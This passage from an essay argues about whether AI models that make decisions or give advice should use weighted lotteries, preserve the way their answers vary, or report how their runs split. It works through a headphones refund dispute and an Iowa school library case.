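Jain and colleagues therefore recommend lotteries for some scarce goods, with better odds for people who have stronger claims. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who argues that when people have claims to something they can't all receive, fairness requires giving each of them a chance at it. If two patients need the same kidney and their chances of survival are 51% and 49%, always choosing the first gives the second no chance, even though their claim is almost as strong.

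Another philosopher, Brad Hooker, objects that it would be very unfair if someone with a far weaker claim won such a lottery. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which gives some of the places to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots among those near the cut-off. In one of their simulations, the partial lottery lowered expected utility (the share of selected people who turn out to be good choices) by about 2%. It also reduced systemic exclusion by more than 20% when there were more than two decision-makers. On real data about unemployed people in Switzerland, drawing lots for half of the places in a support programme reduced utility by only 0.8%.

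This argument doesn't apply well to the headphones dispute. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice because a court should judge each defendant separately, not in competition with others. Refunds are similar, since paying one customer doesn't use up another's refund. If posting by day 30 satisfies the terms, every customer who met that deadline should be paid. The argument is much stronger for a grant panel or an employer that uses a model to choose among nearly equal candidates.

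A model's ordinary variation also isn't the kind of lottery they want. They reject inconsistency among human decision-makers as a substitute, because social biases can concentrate the bad outcomes on marginalised groups and people's chances aren't matched to their claims. The same criticism applies to a chatbot, because the customer's 30% chance is a by-product of training and wording, and nobody set it by weighing the customer's claim.

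Another reason to keep variation is that it can represent disagreement among people. If 60% of people thought that posting counts and 40% thought that arrival does, a model could be designed to give each answer in the same proportion of sessions. Its replies across many users would then reflect the range of human views instead of always repeating the majority's. Today's models would first have to vary more on some questions, since their answers about what is reasonable tend to vary less than people's.

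Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry about "ambiguity collapse", in which a model picks one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally settle the meaning. They accept that models often have to choose a meaning to be useful, but they give an example of what people can lose. To comply with a state law, an Iowa school district asked ChatGPT which library books contained "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case, and a plain yes or no hides that from the librarian.

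In their view, it might be worse if all models gave the same answer, because people would see a consensus that doesn't exist. A customer who gets two opposite replies about the headphones at least learns that the terms are unclear, a warning that repeatable output and majority votes would remove.

### Showing the variation or drawing once

These are good reasons to preserve disagreement, but they don't require a chatbot to give each user a different answer at random. A user who sees one reply from a model that mirrors public opinion can't tell that 40% of people disagree. Telling every user about the 60/40 split would represent both groups better, and nobody could gain by asking again. It would also give the Iowa librarian the warning about the Bible on the first try.

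If a decision has to be made by chance, one draw is enough. Unlimited draws would defeat the purpose of a weighted lottery, because persistence would count for more than the strength of a claim. Someone with a 30% chance per draw who gets five draws will win at least once 83% of the time, more often than someone with a 70% chance who gets one draw. The people most likely to keep trying may be those with the most time, money or technical skill.

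Even if each employer strictly limits applicants to one try, different employers could still make separate draws or use different models, so that one flawed system doesn't exclude the same applicant everywhere.

In the headphones dispute, a chatbot that only gives advice could show both readings and how the runs split between them. A service that has to decide could pick one session at random and keep its result. If it also reported the split, it would sometimes have to tell the shop that 14 of 20 runs supported the shop but the binding run favored the customer. The shop would probably find that hard to accept, even if it had agreed to the procedure. The shop might prefer that a person decide close cases and explain the choice, although that person might also have decided differently on another day.
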